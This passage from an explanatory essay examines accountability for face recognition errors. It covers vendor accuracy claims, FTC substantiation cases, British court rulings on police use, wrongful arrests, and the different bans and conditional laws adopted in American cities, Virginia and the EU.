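The district depended heavily on people with an interest in the sale. Schwarz (2020) reported in *Affidavit of Daniel Schwarz* that a records request had turned up no research on whether face recognition was effective. Schwarz made the sworn statement for the New York Civil Liberties Union, which was representing parents in a lawsuit over the system. The electrical contractor who installed the cameras said his firm was relying on the manufacturer's engineers "to set our expectations". The district's own security consultant had received payment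 as a "partner" of SN Technologies.

In August 2019 the company's chief executive, KC Flynn, told the district by email that its algorithm, which it licensed from the French firm id3, had ranked 49th out of 139 in NIST's tests for racial bias. Patrick Grother, who ran the tests, said NIST had never tested an id3 algorithm that matched that description. "They're not even close," he said of the numbers, according to Vice's *Facial Recognition Company Lied to School District About Its Racist Tech*. Grother also said he had warned a lawyer for the district in 2019.

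An accounting firm then checked the company's figures. SN Technologies had said that its algorithm misidentified Black men twice as often as white men, and Black women ten times as often. In October 2019 the accountants reported that the NIST results for the id3 algorithm showed 4 times as often for Black men and 16 times for Black women. SN Technologies had paid for this review, which suggests that a review can contradict the vendor that funds it. Because the accountants relied on NIST's results, they could not show how AEGIS performed in Lockport's corridors.

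Flynn denied that the company had misled the district. He said the accountants had verified an accuracy above 99.9% regardless of race or gender. That claim and the factor of 16 can both be true. For example, if the false match rate were 0.005% for white men and 0.08% for Black women, accuracy would be above 99.9% for both groups. A parent whose Black daughter walks past the cameras several times a day needs to know the false match rate for Black women.

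NIST's finding about children also mattered in Lockport's schools. The state let the district use the system only if no students were on the hot list, according to Time's *New York Bans Facial Recognition in Schools*. This probably reduced false alarms, because strangers of different ages are less likely to match, but nobody seems to have given the district a false alarm rate for students' faces checked against a list of adults.

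The district had both Grother's warning and the accountants' report before it activated the system, but nothing obliged it to resolve the contradiction first. The company's claims were therefore only part of the problem. The district stopped using the system later in 2020, and the state banned face recognition in schools in 2023. DeCandia, a state education official, said schools might be allowed to use it one day "if the technology can prove itself", according to WAMC's *New York State bans facial recognition technology in schools* (2023).

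### Evidence before advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before publishing it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article about the case that established the rule in 1972, explains that an unsupported claim is unlawful even if it is true. The FTC therefore has to show only that the seller lacked adequate evidence that the product worked, not that the product fails.

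The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists six factors that determine how much evidence a seller needs. Four of them are what is being sold, what the advertisement says about it, how hard the evidence is to obtain and how much of it experts would expect. The other two are what people gain if the claim is true and what they lose if it is false, which are much like the benefit and harm that determine when a buyer should approve a system. An advertiser who refers to specific evidence must have at least that evidence. In an example from FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an advertiser who says that two out of three doctors recommend a pain reliever needs a reliable survey showing this.

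In December 2024 the FTC applied the rule to IntelliVision, a Californian company that makes face recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and told business customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had no tests to support either claim. It had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 none of its algorithms was among the 100 with the lowest miss rates in verification. The company also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

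Because "bias" has several meanings, IntelliVision could have argued that it meant something other than unequal error rates. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to settle what the word means, but argued that a company that leaves the meaning open must "bear the burden of substantiating all reasonable interpretations" of its claim. Vendors can reduce what they must substantiate by making narrower claims, such as stating the false match rate for each group at a named threshold on NIST's mugshots.

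IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement order, which became final in January 2025, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". Each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

The rule has gaps. The FTC does not approve advertisements in advance, and IntelliVision's claims about bias stayed on its website from late 2018 to early 2024. The rule also requires no evidence from a vendor that makes no claims. Nor does it cover how buyers use the technology, which was the issue in the FTC's earlier case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

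Accurate scores can also mislead. The vendor ROC (2025) used its NIST results to call itself "the leading American-made solution for mission-critical applications", but a ranking among American vendors leaves out much of the competition. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) described many leading products as "near perfect with over 99.7% accuracy overall". Readers could easily take this as a promise about street cameras. Ferguson's reasoning suggests that a vendor using such a figure to sell street cameras would need evidence from comparable conditions.

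### Five questions about a quoted score

Craig Watson, a manager at NIST, told The Washington Post that users need to "know your algorithm, know your data and know your use case". A buyer can turn this advice into questions that the vendor must answer in writing:

- Which version did NIST test? An update can make things worse for some people. A newer algorithm from the Russian company NtechLab made fewer false matches for white men and women than its predecessor, but its rate for Black men rose from just over 0.25% to nearly 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *NIST benchmarks show facial recognition technology still struggles to identify Black faces*. The contract should require new results before the vendor replaces the tested version.
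- Which images did the test use? In the 2019 study, Black people had the lowest miss rates on mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates than others on the poorer border pictures. The study used no pictures from surveillance cameras or the internet.
- Which task did the software perform? Gerchick and Cagle explain that a search can count as successful if the right face appears anywhere on a list of candidates, even though an officer may then pick the wrong one. This is a weakness of laws that require a minimum NIST score, as Virginia's does. Parker quotes NIST's statement that differences in false positives are "immaterial" in such searches, but the same passage of the study cites evidence that human reviewers can perform poorly.
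- Which threshold did the testers set? At least six of the ten identification algorithms that ITIF examined had more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another. The vendor should give both error rates, for each group, at the threshold the buyer will use.
- On what date did NIST run the test, and had the test changed since the last score? In early 2019 NIST replaced its mugshots with a set that had fewer labelling errors, and measured miss rates fell substantially. A vendor that compared its scores from before and after the change could have presented NIST's better labels as its own progress.

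## Deciding who answers for errors after deployment

Lockport's school district switched on its cameras without resolving the doubts about the vendor's figures, which no law required it to resolve. Elsewhere, courts and regulators decided who should have checked a system after it was already in use. British judges put the duty on the police force that used the software, and the FTC put it on the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. People the police arrested by mistake have usually had to sue.

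### Bridges against South Wales Police

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, believed police cameras had scanned his face twice. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force used live face recognition about 50 times from May 2017 to April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

On 21 December 2017, Bridges passed within ten feet of a police van on a busy shopping street. The software was comparing faces with those of 919 suspects and people wanted on warrants. It reported ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018, Bridges was protesting outside an arms fair where police were using the system again. It reported one possible match, which was correct, and police arrested nobody.

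Bridges could not prove that the cameras had scanned him. The police could not check either, because the system immediately deletes the data of anyone who does not match a person on the watchlist. They accepted his account "for pragmatic reasons". If they had insisted on proof, his case could have failed because of the deletion, which is meant to protect his privacy.

The High Court dismissed his claim in September 2019. In August 2020 he won his appeal on three of five grounds.

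| What Bridges argued | Outcome | The judges' main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The interference with private life lacked a sufficient legal basis | Succeeded | Officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where |
| The two deployments were disproportionate | Failed | The effect on each passer-by was negligible |
| The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Succeeded | It wrongly assumed that the force was meeting privacy law |
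| The High Court should have ruled on the force's policy for sensitive data | Failed | The policy requirement was newer than both deployments, and official guidance was still to come |
| The force had neglected its equality duty | Succeeded | It had never checked the software for bias by race or sex |

The force's watchlists could include "persons where intelligence is required", a category about as vague as Tampa's "valuable intelligence". The judges thought the force's category could cover anyone of interest to the police. The force's documents also did not require any reason to expect people on the watchlist to be at the chosen place.

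When assessing proportionality, the judges refused to add up small effects on many people, saying it was "not a question of simple multiplication". The expected-value calculation for approving a system does add them up, so a tiny harm to 500,000 people can outweigh a large harm to one. But Bridges had challenged only two specific deployments, and the judges accepted that a court might have to consider everyone affected if someone challenged a general policy.

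### A duty to look for bias

British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, without claiming that it was. The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in this argument because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking such information. The police therefore had to look for bias even if Bridges had not proved it.

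The police pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that this review gave the force no information about bias in the software.

Police constable Dominic Edgell examined 290 alarms, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. White north Europeans accounted for about 98% of both the correct and the false alarms, and he saw no bias. But he did not know who had passed the cameras without setting off an alarm, so he could not calculate a false alarm rate for any group.

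By his figures, the software was right in 34% of the alarms for men but only 18% of those for women. Many of the false alarms for women involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces, which may explain part of the gap. Fewer wanted women may also have walked past. The figures were not enough to establish whether the software was biased.

The vendor, a subsidiary of NEC, gave the force only limited help. Its manager Paul Roberts testified that the training photographs showed roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but he would not release the exact make-up of the collection because it was commercially sensitive. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that without this information the force could not tell whether the training data were biased.

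The judges did not decide which of them was right. They held that the vendor's secrecy "may be understandable" but did not release the force from its duty, which the force could not delegate. The force had not tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no "unacceptable bias".

It is fair to hold a police force responsible even for data that it cannot get, because the force chooses its supplier and can refuse to buy a product that nobody may test, a choice that passers-by do not have. If a vendor's secrecy were an excuse, police would have a reason to prefer secretive vendors.

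The force also did not need the training photographs. Even a balanced set does not guarantee equal error rates, which testers can measure directly by running the finished software on volunteers from different groups. The National Physical Laboratory ran such a test for the London and South Wales forces, but the results came out in March 2023, almost six years after South Wales Police began its trial.

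The duty requires only reasonable steps, and it concerns how a public body reaches a decision rather than what it decides. The judges set no maximum difference between groups, so a force that measured a difference and considered it rigorously could still decide to use the software. But they rejected the idea that a trial deserves a looser standard, since a trial is when a force most needs to gather such information.

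Bridges received a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which both sides agreed was a sufficient remedy.

### Thompson and Carlo against the Metropolitan Police

On 23 February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, they held him for more than 20 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. Human review is likely to be a weak check on such a match, because brothers often look alike to people too.

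Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much discretion. The High Court unanimously dismissed their claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). Unlike the South Wales documents, the Met's policy of September 2024 had clear criteria for watchlists and limited the cameras to hotspots for crime or missing persons, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggested that a particular person would be.

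According to Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, the Met finds crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and selecting those with crime rates in the top quarter for the local police area. The claimants objected that the policy also let police use "operational experience", but the judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

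The Met did not have to prove that its system worked. The claimants had not challenged the policy's proportionality, and the judges refused to admit expert reports on the system's reach and effectiveness because the reports did not help decide whether the policy was lawful. The claimants also did not rely on the equality duty, which Page calls a missed opportunity. The judgment therefore leaves the Bridges ruling on bias intact, and police misread the judgment if they cite it as proof that face recognition is accurate or fair.

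Thompson said he intended to appeal. The Met had already paid him a settlement for his damages claim. Big Brother Watch reports that the Met also removed broad watchlist categories, such as "associates" of other people on the list, after the legal action began.

In a separate case, Clearview AI and the UK data protection regulator dispute how far British data protection law applies outside the country. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in October 2026, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (Crane, 2026). If the law does not apply to a foreign vendor, people in Britain may have to rely on the duties of whoever uses the vendor's software.

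### Rite Aid

The equality duty binds British public bodies. In the United States, the FTC used consumer protection law against Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. Employees uploaded tens of thousands of pictures to a list of suspects, many blurry or dark, and the company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". For most people on the list, an alarm came with instructions for staff to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

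Rite Aid's face recognition software sent staff after the wrong people. In one five-day period, it raised more than 900 alarms for a single photograph in over 130 stores across the country. Employees in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020, and within months it had produced over 1,000 alarms, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Rite Aid could detect these errors without laboratory tests because its own alarms placed one person in too many places at once.

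The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked either of its two vendors whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy. The first vendor's disclaimer offered "no representations or warranties" about the accuracy and reliability of its face recognition. Rite Aid also allegedly failed to enforce its standards for pictures, train staff about false alarms or track how often they occurred. As a result, it had no reasonable basis for believing that any alarm was likely to be right.

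The disclaimer may have protected the vendor from claims by Rite Aid, but the FTC still brought a complaint against Rite Aid and a subsidiary, whose own staff had planned and supervised the system. The disclaimer should have warned Rite Aid that it would have to test the product itself. The rule that the FTC applied to IntelliVision's advertising a year later would have been little use against a vendor that made no promises.

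Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It must also delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses any automated biometric security system, it must:

- have solid proof of accuracy before switching the system on;
- notify people in writing when it adds them to the system or takes action against them because of it;
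- investigate complaints and reply in writing;
- shut the system down if it has reason to believe that errors contribute to a risk of harm.

Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations, as Murphy reported in *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, so the settlement does not establish that they were true. The settlement came three years after the company stopped using the system. The terms the FTC announced require proof before use, but only from Rite Aid and only after eight years of alleged harm. They included no compensation for customers, and Rite Aid was already bankrupt.

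### Arrests after a match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

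The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result. Before they put a matched person in a photo line-up, they must have independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The department also agreed to train its officers and to review cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

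By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. The count includes only cases that became public. It is also little help in estimating how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody publishes a nationwide number of arrests that follow matches.

Britain has had similar cases. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held him for almost ten hours, although he thought the suspect looked about ten years younger. His photograph was in the police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Also in January 2026, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man who had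 spent 13 hours in custody after a face recognition match.

### "Only a lead"

Police commonly reply that a match is only a lead and that officers decide whom to arrest. British police chiefs tell forces to treat matches as intelligence, not fact. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said its officers had relied on their own visual comparison of him with the suspect. But it had also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

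The reply is partly right, because software cannot detain anyone and officers could have avoided the mistake by checking where Choudhury had been that day. But the national system searches about 19 million police photographs and may find an innocent lookalike if the real burglar is not on file. An officer who then notices the similarity has mostly repeated the search rather than found independent evidence. A witness who picks the same person from a set of photographs can make the same mistake, so Detroit's rule on line-ups matters.

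The software and the officers can therefore both help cause the same wrongful arrest. Blaming the officers may help the vendor, but it does not help the police force, which employs them.

### Finding out that software was involved

Choudhury at first blamed his arrest on racism. He learned about the software a week later, after filing a complaint, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Rite Aid did not tell customers about its system and told employees not to reveal it, so a customer who was thrown out could easily have blamed a suspicious manager.

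This secrecy affects some legal claims more than others. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* lists false imprisonment, data protection, privacy and equality law as the grounds of Choudhury's claim. For false imprisonment, an English claimant only has to prove the detention, and the police must then justify it. But someone who argues that biased software led to the arrest needs to know that the police ran a search, and preferably which software version and threshold they used and which other faces the search returned.

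The police or the vendor hold those records. A duty to disclose them would let the arrested person's lawyer see whether officers had any evidence besides the resemblance. A duty to give written notice, like Rite Aid's, would also help people who never face charges and so never see the prosecution's files. Neither duty helps if nobody kept the records. In that case, a court could presume that the match led to the arrest unless the police can show otherwise, which would give them a reason to keep proper logs.

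When scans match nobody, keeping every passer-by's face to help future claimants would create a privacy problem bigger than the problem it solved. The police can instead count these scans and measure errors with volunteers.

### Proof before use or liability after harm

| | Proof before use | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Tests, delay and the loss of any benefit in the meantime | Injuries to the first victims, then legal fees and compensation |
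| Whom it protects | Everyone who would encounter the system, including people who would never learn of an error | People who can trace an error and prove their loss |
| Where it fails | The software, the site or the staff's behaviour changes after the test | The harm stays hidden, is too small to sue over or exceeds what the defendant can pay |

Liability encourages careful testing only if enough victims win compensation. Suppose a shop's software leads to 100 wrongful confrontations, each causing $5,000 of harm, and only five customers find out, sue and win. The customers lose $500,000 in total, but the shop pays $25,000. A $100,000 test that prevented half of the confrontations would save customers $250,000 but would save the shop only $12,500 in compensation. The shop therefore has no financial reason to run the test, even though the test would save customers more than it costs. Each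 winner's compensation would have to be 20 times their harm to make up for the 95 customers who never win.

Police forces feel this pressure even less, because taxpayers usually pay the settlements. Detroit's new rules may therefore prevent more wrongful arrests than the $300,000 settlement will.

Proof before use would have worked better against Rite Aid's failures, since even a short trial would probably have exposed software that matched the same person in places all over the country. It would have done less for Williams, because a good accuracy score would not have stopped a detective from treating a resemblance as evidence, and no test can cover every pair of brothers who look alike. The strongest argument for liability is that it covers mistakes nobody thought to test for and doesn't delay systems that turn out to be harmless.

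A buyer can combine the two by dividing responsibility in the contract. The vendor would prove its error rates for a named version and pay if the product exceeded them. The buyer would test the system at its own site, control the watchlist and answer to anyone its staff wrongly stopped. A vendor that insists on a disclaimer like the one Rite Aid accepted wants the buyer to carry both risks, and the buyer should at least demand a lower price or choose another supplier.

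## Setting the rule that applies before anything is shown

A contract can divide responsibility for errors only after a government has let the police use the system. Some rule has to apply while the evidence is missing or disputed, and American governments have tried four default rules for face recognition.

| Default | What would change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Police may use it until someone shows harm | Critics prove harm | Tampa in 2001 |
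| Police may use it under conditions | The police or the vendor fail a condition | Virginia since 2022 |
| Police must wait | Supporters supply the evidence, or win the law, that the rule calls for | Virginia from 2021 to 2022 |
| Police may not use it, whatever tests show | Legislators change their minds about surveillance | San Francisco since 2019 |

A pause and a ban both keep face recognition out of use. An excellent test result from a vendor may be a reason to end a pause, but it is not a reason to lift a ban on surveillance.

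### What the cities gave as their reasons

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. The ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information from it.

San Francisco's ban grew out of a policy review that began after the false arrest of Denise Green, which followed an error by a licence plate reader (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). But the ordinance's findings contain no error rates. They state that the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that the technology will "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". They also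 say it will make racial injustice worse, which could refer to unequal errors, unequal policing or both.

For other surveillance technology, such as licence plate readers, the same ordinance requires a department to write an impact report, which includes what other governments have learned about the product's effectiveness. The city's legislators must also approve a policy before the department acquires any equipment, even if it is borrowed or donated, so San Francisco's police could not accept a free trial the way Tampa's did.

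Other cities gave more weight to errors. City of Somerville's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019) compares face surveillance to "requiring every person to carry and display a personal photo identification card", but also calls the technology "far less accurate" for women, young people and people of colour. Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance Technology in Boston* (2021) cites lower accuracy for African American and Asian American faces. Ricardo Arroyo, one of its sponsors, spoke of "an obvious racial bias" and a "chilling effect" on protest. GBH's *Boston lawmakers vote to ban use of facial recognition technology* (2020) supported the claim of racial bias with an error rate of up to 35% for darker-skinned women. That figure matches the results of *Gender Shades*, which did not test identification.

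Jackson, Mississippi, said face recognition had "been shown to programmatically misidentify people of color, women, and children". Portland, Maine, was more concerned about the rights of "people who live in highly policed neighborhoods", according to MacMillan (2024). MacMillan cites the Security Industry Association's count that 21 cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use. When a council gives both errors and surveillance as reasons for a ban, it is unclear whether it would lift the ban if the errors disappeared.

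### Hartzog and Selinger on accuracy

Law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger have made the strongest argument for banning face recognition even if it is accurate. According to Northeastern University, Hartzog accepts that regulation or better algorithms could solve the accuracy problems, but thinks solving them would not lead to better outcomes.

The argument starts from obscurity. Strangers can see us in the street but usually don't know who we are, and finding out takes effort. Face recognition removes that effort. People can't leave their faces at home as they can their phones, and governments already hold photographs of most adults. Hartzog argues that the most attractive benefits, such as catching criminals and finding missing people, would require "cameras everywhere" and widely shared databases, so a city cannot have the full benefit without the surveillance. *The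 Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) adds that the technology threatens free expression and democratic accountability and is badly underregulated.

In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that the law should not allow even the uses that seem benign, because they get people used to the technology. He adds that current American laws speed this up, and concludes that a ban is "the only appropriate response". On this view, a more accurate system is more dangerous because it is better at tracking people.

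The claim about cameras everywhere fits live street surveillance much better than a detective comparing one photograph of a suspect with a file of mugshots. Hartzog and Selinger's case against the detective's search depends on their prediction that small uses grow into large ones. The evidence for that prediction is mixed. London's police went from ten trials to cameras fixed to lampposts, and New Orleans officers went from searching photographs to receiving live alerts. But Virginia legalised photograph searches in 2022, and hardly any police department there reported using them in the next two years.

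### The case against bans

Police and their supporters argue that a ban prevents useful applications of face recognition along with harmful ones. Glenn Davis, a Virginia state delegate, said the software only did the work of officers who would otherwise "look through hundreds of photos", according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). Virginia's law lists uses that few people would oppose, such as identifying a dead person or a victim of trafficking. It also lets a defendant use a match as evidence of innocence. A complete ban rules out all of these, as well as any local trial to find out how much the technology helps.

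Davis's comparison leaves out scale. An officer who looks through photographs by hand gets tired after a few hundred, which limits how many people the police can search for. Software that searches millions of faces in seconds removes that limit, which is what worries Hartzog and Selinger.

The police also had little evidence of the benefit. Boston Magazine's *In Landmark Vote, Somerville City Council Blocks Law Enforcement* reports that Scott Hovsepian, president of the Massachusetts Coalition of Police, defended the technology's "potential to be an incredibly useful tool". In New Orleans, police superintendent Shaun Ferguson said that "technology is needed to solve these crimes" after homicide reports rose 67% in two years, according to Dave (2022). The increase shows an urgent problem, but not that face recognition would solve it. The two years also began before the city's ban took effect.

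### Objections that weaken and objections that don't

An objection based on errors weakens as the software improves. Suppose a city values the benefit of face recognition on its streets at 10, the harm from errors at 8 and the harm from surveillance at 4. The total harm of 12 exceeds the benefit, so the city should refuse. If a new version makes 90% fewer errors, the total harm falls to 4.8 and the city should accept. But if the harm from errors were instead 2 and the harm from surveillance 12, the same improvement would lower the total only from 14 to 12.2, and the city should still refuse.

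London's early trials produced 8 confirmed matches from 42 alarms. By 2025, the police there reported ten false alarms among more than three million faces. This leaves people who objected mainly to mistakes with a much weaker case, but the objection to police scanning so many faces is stronger than it was in 2019.

Campaigners who would oppose even a perfect system therefore take a risk if they lead with errors. In ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), six organisations avoided this by opposing any police use "in principle", whatever test results vendors claimed. But they also have to support their objection with evidence. A claim that police will abuse the power to identify people depends on who is on the watchlists, who can search them and what happens to officers who break the rules. Strict limits would weaken the objection if police obeyed them, but a higher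 test score would not.

### Three companies stop selling

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies imposed their own pauses. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law.

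Congress did not pass such a law within the year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely. Microsoft went further in May 2024 by barring American police from using its Azure OpenAI service, which provides access to AI models, for face recognition. IBM's position was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 it took a contract of about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that included face matching. IBM said this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

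None of the three companies promised to resume sales once an independent test showed that its product was accurate enough. They waited for legislators to act, so the pauses gave nobody a reason to produce better evidence. Each company also decided what its own pause covered. Meanwhile, specialised suppliers such as Clearview and NEC kept selling to police.

### Virginia writes a score into law

A 2021 Virginia law barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. The legislature passed such a statute a year later. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) called the new statute the most stringent law in the country and noted that every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus had voted for it. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but the vote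 is on the public record.

Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) allows 14 kinds of use, including identifying someone whom police reasonably suspect of a crime. Police may not track an identified person through public places in real time, and they may not cite a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. The state's purchasing division may approve only algorithms that NIST has tested and that have shown:

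- "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant sets of NIST's images;
- "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the vendor, has a neutral agency judge the evidence, and keeps out the worst products. It also spares small police departments from designing their own tests. Vendors must supply new NIST results every year.

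But the 98% refers only to misses. The clause allows a miss rate of 2% and sets no limit on false matches, which lead to wrongful arrests. Software that declared every pair of faces a match would find all the true ones. NIST normally prevents this by fixing the false match rate, but the law does not specify one.

The subgroup condition is also weaker than many people believed. LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022), a summary of the bill, describes a score of 98% "across all demographic groups", as did one of the sponsors. The enacted text requires 98% overall and, separately, "minimal" variation between groups, which it does not define. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the test photographs, and the software misses 10% of its members but only 1.1% of everyone else. The software still scores 98% overall, and an official would have to decide whether a gap of almost nine percentage points is minimal.

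An accuracy minimum set in a statute also goes out of date. By 2023 the best algorithms missed 0.1% of people in searches of mugshots, so Virginia's minimum permits 20 times as many misses. The tested version also may not be the one in use. Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) says that the State Police's software received automatic algorithm updates during routine maintenance. Unlike Washington State, Virginia has no clause that lets outsiders test the product themselves.

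A better clause would set each group's maximum rates of false matches and missed matches at the threshold police will use. Legislators could let a public body tighten these limits every year. They would still need other rules for harms that no score measures. For example, *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* criticizes Virginia's law for not mentioning protests, whereas Colorado's bill prohibited using the technology to record people exercising their free-speech rights.

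### New Orleans loosens its ban

New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after the news site The Lens reported that police had been using it despite years of denials (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*, The Lens, 2020). In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use it to investigate 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022).

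Before the vote, councilmember Lesli Harris told the police, "you have no data sitting here today telling me that this actually works". Superintendent Ferguson admitted that there was not much data from before the ban. Harris supported an amendment that would have required the police to report on the technology's effectiveness, along with protections for people seeking abortions and for same-sex couples. The amendment failed, according to WWL-TV. The council changed the default without requiring proof that the technology worked, either before or after the change. In August it added some conditions but dropped a plan to require police to get a judge's approval, because the judges wanted to know more about the technology first, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

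Under the new rules, police had to send a still picture to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. They also had to report their searches to the council and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool". Investigators complained that the process was slow. The process helped with only one arrest between October 2022 and May 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

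Meanwhile, officers were getting matches from a much larger system. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had more than 200 face recognition cameras on the streets. From early 2023, the system compared passers-by with a watchlist Lagarde had compiled and sent the names and locations of possible matches to officers' phones. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests. The police included none of these cases in their mandatory reports to the council.

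Comparing 34 arrests with one does not establish that the system works well, because nobody published the number of false alerts. In 2023 the watchlist contained more than 30,000 people. If two strangers had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a list that long would produce a false alarm for about 3% of passers-by. Lagarde could have set a stricter threshold, but no outsider knew what the threshold was.

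The district attorney, Jason Williams, compared Lagarde's alerts to a tip from a neighbour looking out of her window. The comparison is not a fair one, because Lagarde did more than volunteer information. Detectives also sent Project NOLA pictures and asked for help finding suspects, so the police were using the system even though they did not own it. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the city's law did not allow live face recognition from a third party.

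Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had the automated alerts turned off in April 2025, after The Washington Post began asking for records. A proposal to authorise live use went before the council, but its sponsor withdrew it that August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

### Europe and the US federal government

The European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law that permits these uses, and that law may be stricter than the Act.

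Before each use, police must persuade a judge or an independent authority that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The police therefore bear the burden of proof every time, but they mainly have to prove that the search is needed. Hartzog and Selinger's worry about normalisation still applies because the exceptions are broad and a city needs cameras and software in place before it can use them in an emergency.

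Britain has been expanding police use of face recognition while it works out the rules. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a ten-week consultation on a legal framework for face recognition and similar technologies. At that time, police in England and Wales had no statute specific to face recognition and relied on their general powers, subject to privacy, data protection and equality law. In January 2026, before the consultation had closed, the government announced plans to increase the number of vans with live face recognition cameras from 10 to 50.

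The US federal government chose to let its own agencies use high-impact AI if they meet certain requirements. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office told them to test such AI under realistic conditions before using it. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code must test the product by submitting queries and checking the answers, much as Buolamwini and Gebru did. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede its work, and small pilots are exempt. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate and does not bind city or state police. The Washington Post found no federal regulations on their use of AI.

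### Did the police obey?

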